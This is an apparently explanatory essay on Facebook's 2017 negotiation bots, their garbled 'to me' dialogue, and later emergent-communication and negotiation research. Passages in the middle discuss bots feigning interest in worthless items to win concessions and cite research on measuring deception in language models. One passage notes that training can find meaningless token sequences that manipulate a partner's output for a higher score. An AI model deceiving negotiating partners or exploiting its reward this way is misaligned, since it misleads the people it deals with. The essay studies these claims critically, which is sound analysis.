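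Mordatch and Abbeel compared agents with and without symbols while the agents could not see each other. When they removed the symbols and let the agents see one another, the agents found substitutes. An agent would point out a landmark by gazing at it, or walk there to guide its partner if gaze was invisible. It would push its partner to the target if the partner could neither see nor hear it.

A recent experiment with simulated robots shows why closing off such routes matters. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, gave one robot a piece of information with four possible values and let it send 2 bits at each decision. In one task, an aerial observer knew where a ground vehicle should drive. Pairs trained without messages never succeeded, a hand-written controller without messages succeeded 24% of the time, and pairs with a learned code succeeded 98.3% of the time. In another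 task, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and each could feel through the object what the other was doing. They succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages, so even a perfect score would not show whether any messages they sent were useful.

### Codes that their makers planned and decoded

The code surprised nobody at OpenAI, where Mordatch worked. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), a post about the same research, opens by announcing work in which agents "develop their own language". It also describes how much adjustment it took to get a readable language.

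Some early agents used a single symbol broken up by silences, like Morse code. The team responded by adding a small penalty for every symbol and an incentive to finish quickly. Other agents used one symbol for an entire sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark", so the team rewarded them for reusing symbols that were already popular. Others referred to landmarks by position, such as topmost or leftmost, until the team gave every agent its own randomly rotated view of the world. The agents then switched to colours. The team also rewarded agents for predicting each other's goals, which encouraged messages that made goals clear. The agents invented the vocabulary themselves, but much of its tidy structure resulted from the team's choices.

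The researchers also added the English labels in the published examples, such as GOTO and BLUE-AGENT, after watching when each symbol appeared. Kottur and colleagues similarly worked out their dictionary by comparing symbols with objects and tasks.

Both teams set out to produce a code, started from symbols with no meaning and decoded the result. Facebook's bots started from English words, and their drift away from English was a by-product of training for points. The starting vocabulary affects how much a transcript can show. The symbol X has no meaning until training gives it one, so if X reliably goes with questions about colour, the agents must have learned that connection in the game. Human readers already know what "balls" means and will tend to read that meaning into the transcript, whether or not it affected the bots.

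### Whether invented codes are efficient or readable

Kahn said in 2026 that the Facebook bots' shorthand conveyed meaning efficiently, which fits a common belief that machines left to themselves will find something better than human language. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) appears to support that belief. In its experiment, two agents had to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. They took an average of 28.7 steps with a code of their own and 43.2 with a code designed by a person.

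The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the task required no messages. Both agents could see the treasure, so each could walk to it and wait, which takes at most eight steps from a corner of the grid. Both groups still did badly. The paper also reports that the invented code carried 2.6 bits of entropy per symbol, which is impossible because a code with four symbols can carry at most 2.

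Chauhan and Bera made a fairer comparison, because their designed and learned codes had the same four symbols. In their task, two robot arms handled one object, and only one arm knew the target. The arms succeeded in 93.6% of trials with the designed code and 56.2% with the learned code, which was statistically no better than the 49.4% without messages. When the researchers began training with a receiver that already understood the designed code, success rose to 85.7%. Some of that gain came from inherited movement skills and extra training, but the result shows that the channel could carry a good code, which the agents had failed to find.

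Their learned codes also worked poorly between agents from different training runs. On the aerial observer task, pairs that had trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time. When the researchers matched senders and receivers from different runs, the success rate fell to 14.4%. Translating one run's symbols into another's recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

Some codes are easier to break into parts with separate meanings. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained agents to report on videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, so that a receiver could tell which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. Kaszyński replaced the receivers at intervals, which favoured codes that a newcomer could learn. The positions in a message came to stand for separate properties in 54% of 80 runs with two senders, and in every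 run with four. Blanking one position lowered accuracy on the property it stood for by about 15% and on the others by less than 3%.

A code can also have stable categories that don't match ours. In Capone (2026), *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, one network saw examples of a rule for changing a grid of coloured cells and sent eight invented symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. The second network relied on these messages, since the share of cells it got right fell from 81% to 36% when it received a message from a different episode. The code grouped 239 rules under only about 50 messages, and these groupings had little relation to how people describe the same rules in English.

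The best recent evidence for efficiency comes from language models that already know English. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one model saw the symptoms of a fictional alien and another had the list of treatments. With 2,000 characters per round, commercial models kept to English and succeeded about 92% of the time. With 150 characters, many pairs developed codes. In one run, "@L12gA" meant a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The pairs that did best used such codes, while pairs that only abbreviated their English tended to run out of characters. Most rounds under the 150-character limit still failed, and pairs that could not discuss their conventions between rounds rarely succeeded.

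Stengel-Eskin and colleagues think most people would struggle to read these messages without time and context. Other models could sometimes learn them from use. The researchers replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and actions but none of the discussions. With one code, the share of successful rounds rose from 84.8% for the original pair to 97.0% for the new pair. With another, it fell from 93.9% to 54.5%. Some newcomers used part of their character budget to ask what a symbol meant, with messages as short as "P7?".

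## How Facebook trained its negotiation bots

Unlike the agents in Task & Talk, Facebook's bots first learned English by imitating people who were bargaining, then practised bargaining for points. The bots that Lewis and colleagues scored and tested with people still wrote readable English after this training. The drift away from English happened in a different set-up, which the team abandoned, where both bots learned at once.

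### The rules and one published deal

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player also sees a private list of what the items are worth to them, with the whole pool worth 10 points. Every item has some value to at least one player and some items have value to both, so the two can't both score 10. They exchange messages in free text until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each player then separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which they may do after 10 turns.

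In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues published, a bot and a person had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the bot, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For the person, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The bot offered the balls in return for the book and hat. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The bot answered "Ok" but then claimed the book and hat again. The person asked whether they would get all the balls, and accepted when the bot confirmed it. The bot scored 10 points and the person 6.

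The person scored more by giving in than they would have by winning the argument, because the book alone was worth only 3 points. The final deal was also Pareto optimal, meaning no other division would have given one player more without giving the other less.

### Learning to imitate people

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the 5,808 human dialogues. They earned $0.15 per dialogue and another $0.05 for a perfect score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1% ended in a deal. They covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the team held back 252 of these combinations for testing.

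The team turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example begins with six numbers, the count and value of each type of item. For the bot in the dialogue above, the numbers would be 1 and 6 for the book, 1 and 4 for the hat, and 3 and 0 for the balls. The conversation follows, with markers showing which lines the player wrote and which it read. Six more numbers at the end record who received what. The network learned to predict the words of both players, so the team could later also use it to simulate a partner.

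A separate part of the network handles the final division. It processes the whole conversation and the bot's own values, then picks the most probable division that gives every item to exactly one player. Two bots reach a deal only when their calculations produce matching answers. Neither bot has to state the deal clearly, and the calculation produces an answer for any text, readable or not.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues later avoided this arrangement in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). They had language models make binding offers through a separate command, because in free text it is often unclear whether a price is an offer or just a remark.

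The bots trained to imitate people wrote fluently but bargained badly. Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, give the example of a bot that hears "I'll take everything" and replies "Sounds good to me!" The bot had learned which replies were likely, and people often agree near the end of a negotiation. When two imitation bots talked to each other, 76% of their messages were exact copies of messages in the training data.

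### Learning to score points

The team then trained the bot by reinforcement learning. In each practice dialogue, the learning bot talked with a fixed partner, which was a copy of the imitation model that did not change. At the end, the training program calculated the credit for the learning bot's words:

R(xₜ) = Σ γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the dialogue, r is the bot's score and μ is the running average of its earlier scores. The sum covers only the words the learning bot wrote. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so credit shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end of the dialogue.

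If a bot that has averaged 6 points scores 9, the difference is 3. The last word gets a reward of 3, and a word 20 places earlier gets 3 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.1. Training then makes these words more probable in similar situations. If the negotiation fails, the bot scores 0, so the difference is −6 and training makes the words less probable.

The formula contains only a word's position and the bot's scores, so it doesn't reward grammar or clarity. The team used two other methods to keep the bot close to English. They paired it with a fixed partner trained only on human dialogues, and after every four reinforcement updates they gave the bot one imitation update on those same dialogues. Reinforcement training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations. In its post, Facebook described this as the model practicing "against itself", which is true only in that both bots began as the same model.

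The team used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, to track how far the bot had moved from human usage. A perplexity of 5 means that the model predicts each word about as well as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. On human test dialogues, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitation bot to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, a small change of about a tenth of a bit per word. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that higher perplexity need not mean worse language, because a bot that makes different offers from people will predict people's messages less well.

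### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The last technique in the paper, rollouts, changes how a bot chooses its messages and requires no further training. Before each turn, the bot generates 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates five possible continuations of the conversation, playing both sides to the end, and calculates the average score. It sends the candidate with the highest average. Simulated deals count for less in the average when the model's prediction of the final division is uncertain, since conflicting entries score zero.

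In an example Lewis gave in the slides, the partner proposes that the bot take one book and leave the rest. If the bot accepts, both simulated endings give it 2 points. If it replies that it needs all three hats, one ending gives it 9 points and the other 6, for an average of 7.5. The bot therefore refuses, even though a human may be more likely to accept.

Rollouts made the bot's choice of messages less typical of people, while reinforcement learning made little difference. The team had each bot rank 2,083 human messages and checked where it placed the one a person had actually sent. That message's average rank was 522nd for the imitation bot, 518th after reinforcement learning and 844th with rollouts. The candidates still came from a model trained on English, so the bot was mostly making unusual choices among ordinary sentences.

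### Scores against bots and people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions, first against the imitation bot and then against people on Mechanical Turk. The table lists each bot's average score followed by its opponent's, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Bot | Score against imitation bot | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
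| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The strongest bot, which used both techniques, easily beat the imitation bot. Two imitation bots earned 10.9 points between them, while the strongest bot and its imitation partner earned 12.5. The strongest bot's own score was 2.9 points above the imitation bot's, but the combined score was only 1.6 points higher, so some of its gain came from finding better deals and some came at its partner's expense. The highest possible average in this game is 7.5 points per player, or 15 for the pair, according to calculations in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024).

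The results against people were less impressive. The strongest bot outscored its human opponents, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2 overall and 8.0 to 7.1 in negotiations that ended in a deal. But it failed to reach a deal in over 40% of its negotiations, and it averaged slightly fewer points overall than the imitation bot. It outscored its opponents largely because they did much worse than the people who faced the imitation bot. The bot that used rollouts without reinforcement learning earned the most points against people.

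The bots failed with people because they had learned to insist. In one dialogue from Lewis's slides, a bot sent the message "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asked whether it was reading what they wrote, then ended the negotiation without a deal. The fixed partner in training was much more likely to give in than people were. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the same mismatch with its own bots. A model trained on human dialogues often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while real people became annoyed.

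Newer language models have the same problem. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play this game against a fixed partner. One model reached a deal with its training partner 89.7% of the time, but with a copy of itself only 56.3%. Another, trained against a much stronger partner, fell from 86.4% to 46.2%. A high score against a fixed partner may therefore reflect that partner's weaknesses more than general negotiating skill.

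The bots in the table could talk to people, and few of their human opponents seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine. Lewis and colleagues read the messages that did not appear in the training data and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English sentences. A common error of the strongest bot was to begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer.

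### Feigned interest and the word "deceive"

Some bots asked for items that were worth nothing to them and later gave the items up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". A news report from the day of the announcement, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), said the bots found ways to be "sneaky".

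In the published example, a bot and a person divided four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the other items were worth nothing to it. The bot first offered the person only the ball, keeping the books even though it had no use for them. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The bot then wrote that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the bot won 10 to 6.

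The bot's opening may well have helped it, because giving up the books made its second offer look generous. But the bot was only making an offer and didn't say what the books were worth. Its second message was accurate, since it did need the hats. The only statement that conflicts with the published values came from the person, for whom the ball was worth 2 points.

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" of bots feigning interest in worthless items but gave no count. They also did not compare how often the trained bots did this with how often the imitation bot or people did. People may ask for worthless items just as often, so the examples can't show that training for points caused the behaviour.

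The bot could plausibly have learned to deceive. People in the training data were generally honest, so the imitation model would give a misleading message a low probability, but reinforcement learning and rollouts would favour such a message if it led to a higher score. The same behaviour could also have a simpler explanation, since worthless items don't change the bot's score, so it has little reason to leave them out of a demand, and a large opening demand works well against a partner that gives in easily. In another example from the slides, the bot asked for the ball and two hats, then settled for the ball and one hat, although the hats were worth nothing to it. Lewis called such behaviour "apparently deliberately deceptive", but the bot could have written the same messages simply because hats didn't affect its score.

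Whether the behavior of Facebook's bots counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. A broad traditional definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. Many philosophers also require an intention to mislead, because the broad definition includes honest mistakes. There is little evidence that Facebook's bots had such an intention. Their rollouts estimate how many points a message will earn, and no step estimates what the partner believes about the bot's values.

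The effect on the listener is easier to test. Abdulhai and colleagues propose a measure that they call belief misalignment:

(error in the listener's beliefs at the end − error at the start) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

A positive result means that the conversation moved the listener further from the truth. In the example with the books, suppose the person first thought there was a 50% chance that the bot valued the books, the opening demand raised this to 80%, and the second offer lowered it to 20%. The bot did not value the books, so the person's error fell from 0.5 to 0.2 overall. By this measure, the bot would have left the person better informed, even though its first message temporarily misled them.

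These percentages are invented, because Lewis and colleagues did not ask people what they thought the bots wanted. Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measure to newer language models playing the same game, using another language model to estimate the listener's beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models that were not instructed to deceive had average scores from 0.11 to 0.48. Across this game and three other tasks, the measure correlated more strongly with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of deceptive messages did (0.67).

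In the published examples, some of the 2017 bots asked for items they did not need, then gave up some or all of them and got good deals. The examples don't establish that the bots caused lasting false beliefs, much less that they intended to.

### The abandoned run with two learning bots

All the reinforcement-trained bots in the table learned against a fixed partner. Lewis and colleagues had also tried joint training, in which reinforcement learning updates both bots. They report in a single sentence that they fixed the second model because updating both had "led to divergence from human language".

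The researchers report no scores for the joint run, in which both bots learned, not even a rate of agreement or perplexity, so it is impossible to know whether the bots became better negotiators as their English deteriorated. They also don't state how many times they tried it or whether it included the regular imitation updates. If it didn't, that could be part of the reason for the drift. Lewis's slides show a few lines of the garbled text, then list the fixed partner and the imitation updates together as ways to maintain human-like language.

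An experiment by He and colleagues tested Facebook's published code with a fixed partner but without the imitation updates or rollouts. The resulting bot tended to choose an offer and repeat the same sentence, such as "i need the ball". People rated its behaviour 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.8 for an imitation bot and 4.6 for other people. It reached a deal with them only 33% of the time. A fixed partner alone was evidently not enough to make a bot talk like a person, but the fault they describe is repetition of readable English, not the garbled text of the early Facebook runs.

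The imitation updates did not completely solve the problem either. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) tested a bot trained with both precautions and found that it repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues. They attributed the problem to using the same parameters to determine what the bot offered and how it phrased the offer, which meant that training for better deals could damage its English. They built a model that first chooses a plan for the next message and then puts it into words, and they used reinforcement learning only on the planning part. This bot repeated itself in 1% of dialogues. In tests with people, it averaged 6.26 points and a language rating of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 6.01 points and 3.52 for a bot built the earlier way.

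Yarats and Lewis also wrote that a model in training can reach high scores by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that its partner never encountered in its own training. This suggests that strange text might also raise the sender's score by happening to push the partner's network towards a generous division. The message would not have to contain any information about what the sender wanted, and a rise in score would look the same whether it did or not.

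Researchers still often train negotiation models against a fixed partner, as Bergemann and colleagues did in 2026. But training both players together does not always ruin a model's language. Liao and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play Facebook's game against each other. After every 500 games, they kept the dialogues with above-average scores and trained the model to imitate them, so both players changed together. Over ten rounds, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 and the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. The dialogues became shorter and less varied, but people who negotiated with the model still reached a deal 76.5% of the time.

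Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, as Facebook had, and trained two separate models against each other. Training penalised each model as its word probabilities moved away from their starting values, and sometimes paired it with older versions of its partner. The two models in the larger pair reached deals with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had taken no part in their training, in 98.4% and 92.7% of games, compared with 86.4% for the best model trained against a fixed partner. If the pair had developed a private code, DeepSeek could hardly have reached deals with them so often.

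Both experiments began with language models that had learned from far more text than 5,808 short negotiations, so they can't show what went wrong in Facebook's joint run. But they suggest that two bots are unlikely to abandon English merely because both are learning.

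## What the odd Facebook dialogue shows

The public evidence about the bots' garbled text is mainly one 12-turn exchange between two agents called Bob and Alice. Adrienne LaFrance published it in The Atlantic on 20 June 2017, and her article survives in full on Nextgov as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*.

Alice's first turn is "balls have zero" followed by eight repetitions of "to me" and a stray "to". Alice's six turns use only three variants of this line. Bob's turns vary more. Five contain one or more "i"s followed by "everything else" and a row of full stops, sometimes with "you" or "can" near the start. The other is a single "i" followed by full stops.

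| Exchange | Times Bob writes "i" | Opening of Alice's reply | Times Alice writes "to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | balls have zero | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | balls have a ball | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | balls have a ball | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | balls have zero | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | balls have 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | balls have zero | 8 |

LaFrance's article doesn't give the pool of items, what they were worth to each bot, or how the negotiation ended. Even with those details, one negotiation could not show whether the bots had a code, because each bot's private values stay the same throughout and readers can't see how its messages would change if those values were different.

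### Why the text could drift

Snopes quotes what Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, told Fast Company: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." That explains why the bots were free to leave English, but not why they ended up with text like this. The most likely reason is how training gave credit to words.

After a high-scoring deal, training made each word the bot had written more probable in the context where it had appeared. Suppose a bot writes "to me" eight times and then another "to", and happens to get a good deal. "To" follows "me" eight times in that message, so the one deal strengthens the habit eight times. A bad deal weakens it in the same way, and if the repetition has no effect on the score, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out on average. But the scoring doesn't correct chance changes in the habit, so they can add up to a large one. Lewis told Snopes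 that the odd usage appeared after thousands of conversations.

The way the bots picked words would have made loops worse. In their main experiments, Lewis and colleagues doubled the numbers from which the network calculates its probabilities, which squares the odds between any two words. If the network gave "to" a probability of 80% and a single alternative 20%, the bot would write "to" about 94% of the time. The chance of making that choice eight times in a row would rise from 17% to 62%. The abandoned runs may well have used the same setting.

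A fixed partner trained on human dialogues prevents some of this drift. If a garbled message makes the partner less likely to enter a matching division, both bots are more likely to score zero, so training discourages such messages. In joint training, the partner also changes. It can learn which division to enter after reading "balls have zero to me to me", and the message then no longer lowers the bots' scores. The partner's own replies may also have drifted by then, and the other bot adjusts to them.

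None of this requires the words to mean anything. It requires only that the two networks produce compatible divisions after processing them.

### A code, a routine or leftover text

If the text was a code, Alice's messages depended on what the items were worth to Alice, and those messages changed how Bob bargained.

The bots might instead have settled on a fixed convention, such as always giving Alice the balls and Bob everything else. The words would then be at most a cue for a routine that both bots followed whatever the items were worth to them. Any fixed division would earn the pair 10 points on average, because the pool is worth 10 points to each bot and the game draws both bots' values in the same random way. Two of Facebook's imitation bots, which negotiated in English, earned only slightly more, 10.9 points between them.

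The text might instead be broken English from a language model damaged by training to score points. The wording fits this explanation well. "Everything else" is a stock phrase in the human negotiations, and "i can" and "to me" are ordinary pieces of bargaining talk. Alice uses "zero" and "0" in the same position, which suggests that the network still treated them as interchangeable, as people do. Two spellings of one number would be odd in an efficient code, unless they had come to mean different things.

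Small dialogue models also tend to repeat themselves before any reinforcement learning. He et al. trained a bot only to imitate people buying and selling on Craigslist, the classified-ads site. When asked whether it had any questions about a fitness tracker, the bot replied in part "i 'm not sure i 'm not sure i 'm interested". In his Language Log post, Liberman wrote that the Facebook text resembled Google Translate's responses to nonsense "for good reasons", and linked to a series of posts about such output.

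Still, garbled English can carry information. If Alice tended to write "zero" when the balls were worth nothing to it and "a ball" when they were worth something, and Bob responded to the difference, the bots would have had a crude code. One can even read the exchange as a negotiation in which Bob keeps claiming everything except the balls and Alice keeps objecting that balls have zero value to it. "Balls have a ball to me" is harder to fit into that reading. To test it, one would first check whether the balls were worth nothing to Alice, but the published exchange doesn't include that value.

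Alice could not have conveyed much in any one turn, because three variants can distinguish at most three alternatives, or about 1.6 bits. Two players can divide a pool of one book, one hat and three balls in 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways, so specifying a division takes 4 bits. But Alice could have spread the information over several turns, or needed to convey only part of it, so this limit does not rule out a code.

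Yarats and Lewis later built a model for the same game that had 50 internal codes for each possible pool of items. Training assigned each message a code based on how well the code predicted the following messages and the eventual deal, regardless of the message's wording. Messages that shared a code were mostly different ways of proposing the same deal. The codes were internal to one network, so they were not a language between bots, but they show what a useful set of signals for this game looks like, with many distinct proposals each connected to a particular outcome. Alice's three lines do not resemble such a set, at least in the one game available.

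### Whether repetition meant quantity

The most popular decoding of the dialogue came from a remark Batra made to Fast Company. Batra said that agents drift away from understandable language and invent code words, "like if I say 'the' five times" and the listener takes it to mean five copies of an item. Batra was illustrating how a code might work, and the word "the" doesn't occur in Bob and Alice's exchange.

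Several outlets treated the illustration as a translation. In Snopes's article, the remark follows a comment that the bots' new usages were "easily decipherable". IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) mentioned a suggestion that the number of repeated words was related to how many items each bot should take, but added that this could be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* more confidently described the text as a rapid optimisation that had stripped out everything superfluous and left "the pure stuff of the deal". The same article quotes Batra's caution that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages", which is hard to reconcile with its own interpretation of the text.

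Alice's lines don't fit the idea that the number of repeats stood for a quantity of items. Four of them contain "to me" eight times each, but a game had at most seven items, including the books and hats. Alice also repeats the phrase more often after "zero" than after "a ball", which is the reverse of what we would expect. A more complicated rule might explain both patterns, but the number of repeats would still add no information in this exchange, because it is always eight after "zero" or "0" and seven after "a ball".

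Bob's repeated "i" could more plausibly stand for a quantity, since the count runs from one to five and all of those are possible quantities. Alice's replies don't follow the count in any simple way. After five "i"s, Alice answers once with "a ball" and once with "0". After one "i", the answers are "a ball" and "zero". Bob's count may still have had an effect, since Alice's replies could also depend on earlier turns, and six exchanges are too few to separate the two influences.

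The number of repeats may just reflect where the program cut the message off. In the June copy, four of Alice's turns are 20 words long and two are 18. People playing the game averaged 7.6 words per turn, so Alice's lines were not shorthand. A bot caught in a loop may never produce the marker that ends its turn, and then only a length limit will stop it. Alice's stray final "to" looks like the result of such a cut.

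Related software has a limit of this kind. thu-coai's *tatk.e2e.rnn_rollout package* documents part of a dialogue-system toolkit that appears to adapt Facebook's negotiation code. It uses the same books, hats and balls, and its bot is named Alice by default. The bot can write at most 20 words per turn unless that setting is changed, although some other functions allow 100. If Facebook's early runs also stopped at 20 words, the number of repeats would depend on that limit and the length of the opening words, and would not be evidence of what Alice was bargaining for.

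The match is only suggestive. The toolkit's developers may have chosen the limit themselves, and the limit doesn't explain why two of Alice's turns stop at 18 words. Bob's turns are also roughly 20 words long if each full stop counts as a word, but a couple seem to run slightly over.

Small discrepancies like these may not matter, because the surviving copies disagree. In Lewis's slides, Alice's first turn has nine "to me"s, and "balls have a ball" has seven the first time and five the second. The copy in The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* gives that line eight, which would make it 20 words long. Fast Company's version of Bob's first line has an extra "can". People evidently didn't copy the repeats carefully, and such errors would corrupt a code based on counting. Testing the quantity reading properly would require the original logs.

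### What the researchers and a linguist said

The best argument that the bots communicated comes from people who had seen more than one dialogue. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that, according to the company's data, conversations like Bob and Alice's sometimes still led to successful negotiations. In other cases, the researchers adjusted the model and got bots that stayed readable but developed bad strategies. Bots could therefore reach a deal without readable text, and readable text did not ensure good bargaining, so the garbled text was not necessarily useless just because it looks like nonsense.

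The spokesperson's statement that the garbled conversations "sometimes" ended in a deal is a weak claim, and it came without a figure. Facebook's ordinary imitation bots reached a deal with each other 87.9% of the time. Two bots that followed a fixed routine would reach a deal every time without exchanging any information. A high combined score would have been better evidence that the bots were exchanging information, because a pair can score much more than 10 points only if the division depends on what the items are worth to each bot.

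Lewis went further in the statement to Snopes, writing that "in some sense" the bots "had a simple language that they could use to communicate with each other". This deserves some weight, since Lewis worked on the experiments and had presumably read many of the conversations, but it is a hedged remark in a statement meant mainly to calm people down. The research paper makes a narrower claim, that updating both bots led to "divergence from human language", which leaves open whether the text had become a working code.

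LaFrance compared the bots with twins who seem to share a private language. Many linguists think such chatter may be a joyful imitation of conversation, without specific meaning. Facebook's researchers told LaFrance that the bots were doing something more like language, but the article doesn't give their reasons.

Batra's comments were mostly about what agents can do in general. The Mary Sue quotes Batra as saying, "It's perfectly possible for a special token to mean a very complicated thought." Batra argued that people break ideas into simpler parts because human cognition is limited, and that a machine need not share that limit. This is a fair point about invented codes, and later experiments have found single symbols that stand for whole messages, but it is not evidence that "balls" or "to me" worked that way in 2017.

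Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* reports a Facebook post that Batra wrote at the end of July, after the story had spread. Batra wrote that the study of agents that invent languages was an established field with publications going back decades, and that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise their reward. A private code would be one such way, and a meaningless phrase that happened to push the partner's network towards a generous division would be another.

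Liberman's view was more mixed than the articles quoting him tended to suggest. He accepted the everyday word "language" for the bots' system, and the bots seemed to him to be an example of artificial agents whose ways of communicating evolve through random drift, convergence and selection. But when LaFrance asked whether "Facebotlish", as Liberman called it, was like a new kind of human language, he answered "Probably not" and said there was too little information to tell. Human languages are basically spoken or gestured, while the bots had only text. He was also unsure whether the system had the word, phrase and sentence structures of human languages.

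His answers concern what to call the system and how it compares with English or Japanese, and they assume that there was a system of communication, which nobody had demonstrated. Liberman described it as a sort of publicity stunt built on an experimental accident, and offered to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from it would be around in ten years.

### Later measurements of drift

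Since 2017, researchers have measured how training a negotiating bot for a score affects its language. The most informative comparison for this purpose, by He and colleagues, used Facebook's game and a new one in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a Craigslist item. They had collected 6,682 human dialogues for the new game.

The researchers trained bots for three different goals: the best outcome for the bot, an equal outcome for both sides, or the longest conversation. For each goal, they built one bot in which reinforcement learning affected every word and another in which it affected only a rough plan, such as "propose a price of 150". The second kind then picked a suitable sentence from a collection written by people. The training partner stayed fixed in every case. People who chatted with the finished bots rated how reasonable and human the bots' behaviour was, from 1 to 5.

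| Training goal | Craigslist, words trained | Craigslist, plans trained | Facebook's game, words trained | Facebook's game, plans trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Best outcome for the bot | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Equal outcome | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Longest conversation | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Human partners were rated 4.3 on Craigslist and 4.6 in Facebook's game. Training on words lowered the bots' ratings in all six comparisons, usually by more than a point. The drop was smallest for the bot that sought equal outcomes in Facebook's game. Most of its offers were reasonable, so people accepted them at once and had little time to notice anything odd.

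On Craigslist, the word-trained bots came to rely on a handful of sentences. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of the output of the bot rewarded for getting the best price, and 100% of the output of the other two. The bot rewarded for long conversations told one seller "it's in good condition condition" twice, although it was the buyer. Its conversations averaged 13.8 turns, compared with 7.8 for the imitation bot, and it earned points for that length whether or not its messages told the other side anything.

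The plan-trained bots deteriorated less, partly because their sentences came from people and could not become ungrammatical. Their ratings still fell in most cases, because a bot can negotiate stubbornly even when its English is grammatical.

Yarats and Lewis found the same trade-off in Facebook's game. When reinforcement learning could change all of a bot's parameters, high scores came with poor language. They also describe repetition as an "extortion tactic", in which a bot makes the same demand until its partner gives in. Alice may just have been holding out in its six similar turns, but that doesn't explain the loops inside each turn.

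With precautions, the bots' language drifted only slightly. People rated the language of a bot built much like the 2017 ones at 3.56 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 3.52 after it, compared with 3.85 for human language. The bot's average bargaining score against people rose from 5.30 to 6.01. For the bot that planned its messages first, the language rating fell by 0.08 and the bargaining score rose by 0.84. Better bargaining therefore didn't depend on abandoning English, which makes it less likely that the 2017 bots drifted for the reason IFLScience reported, that English was too slow or cumbersome for the task.

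These experiments show that heavy repetition can appear when only one bot is learning. Its partner was fixed and couldn't have adopted a new code, so repetition alone is poor evidence that two bots have invented one. However, the experiments don't reproduce Facebook's joint run, and none of their bots wrote anything as strange as Alice's lines.

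## How the "secret language" reports spread

Researchers at the companies were the first to describe these systems in terms of a language. Journalists took up the word and gradually dropped the qualifications around it. The claim of a panicked shutdown appeared about six weeks after Facebook's announcement.

### Google's interlingua becomes a secret language

Google's researchers wrote in their paper's abstract that their analyses hinted at a universal interlingua. Schuster and colleagues were firmer in the company's blog post of 22 November 2016, where they took their map of clustered sentences as a sign that the system had learned to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. They called the translations between Korean and Japanese "reasonable" but gave no scores, so readers of the post couldn't tell that zero-shot translation had done clearly worse than translation through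 English in the paper's tests. They also left out the less tidy map of the Portuguese–Spanish model.

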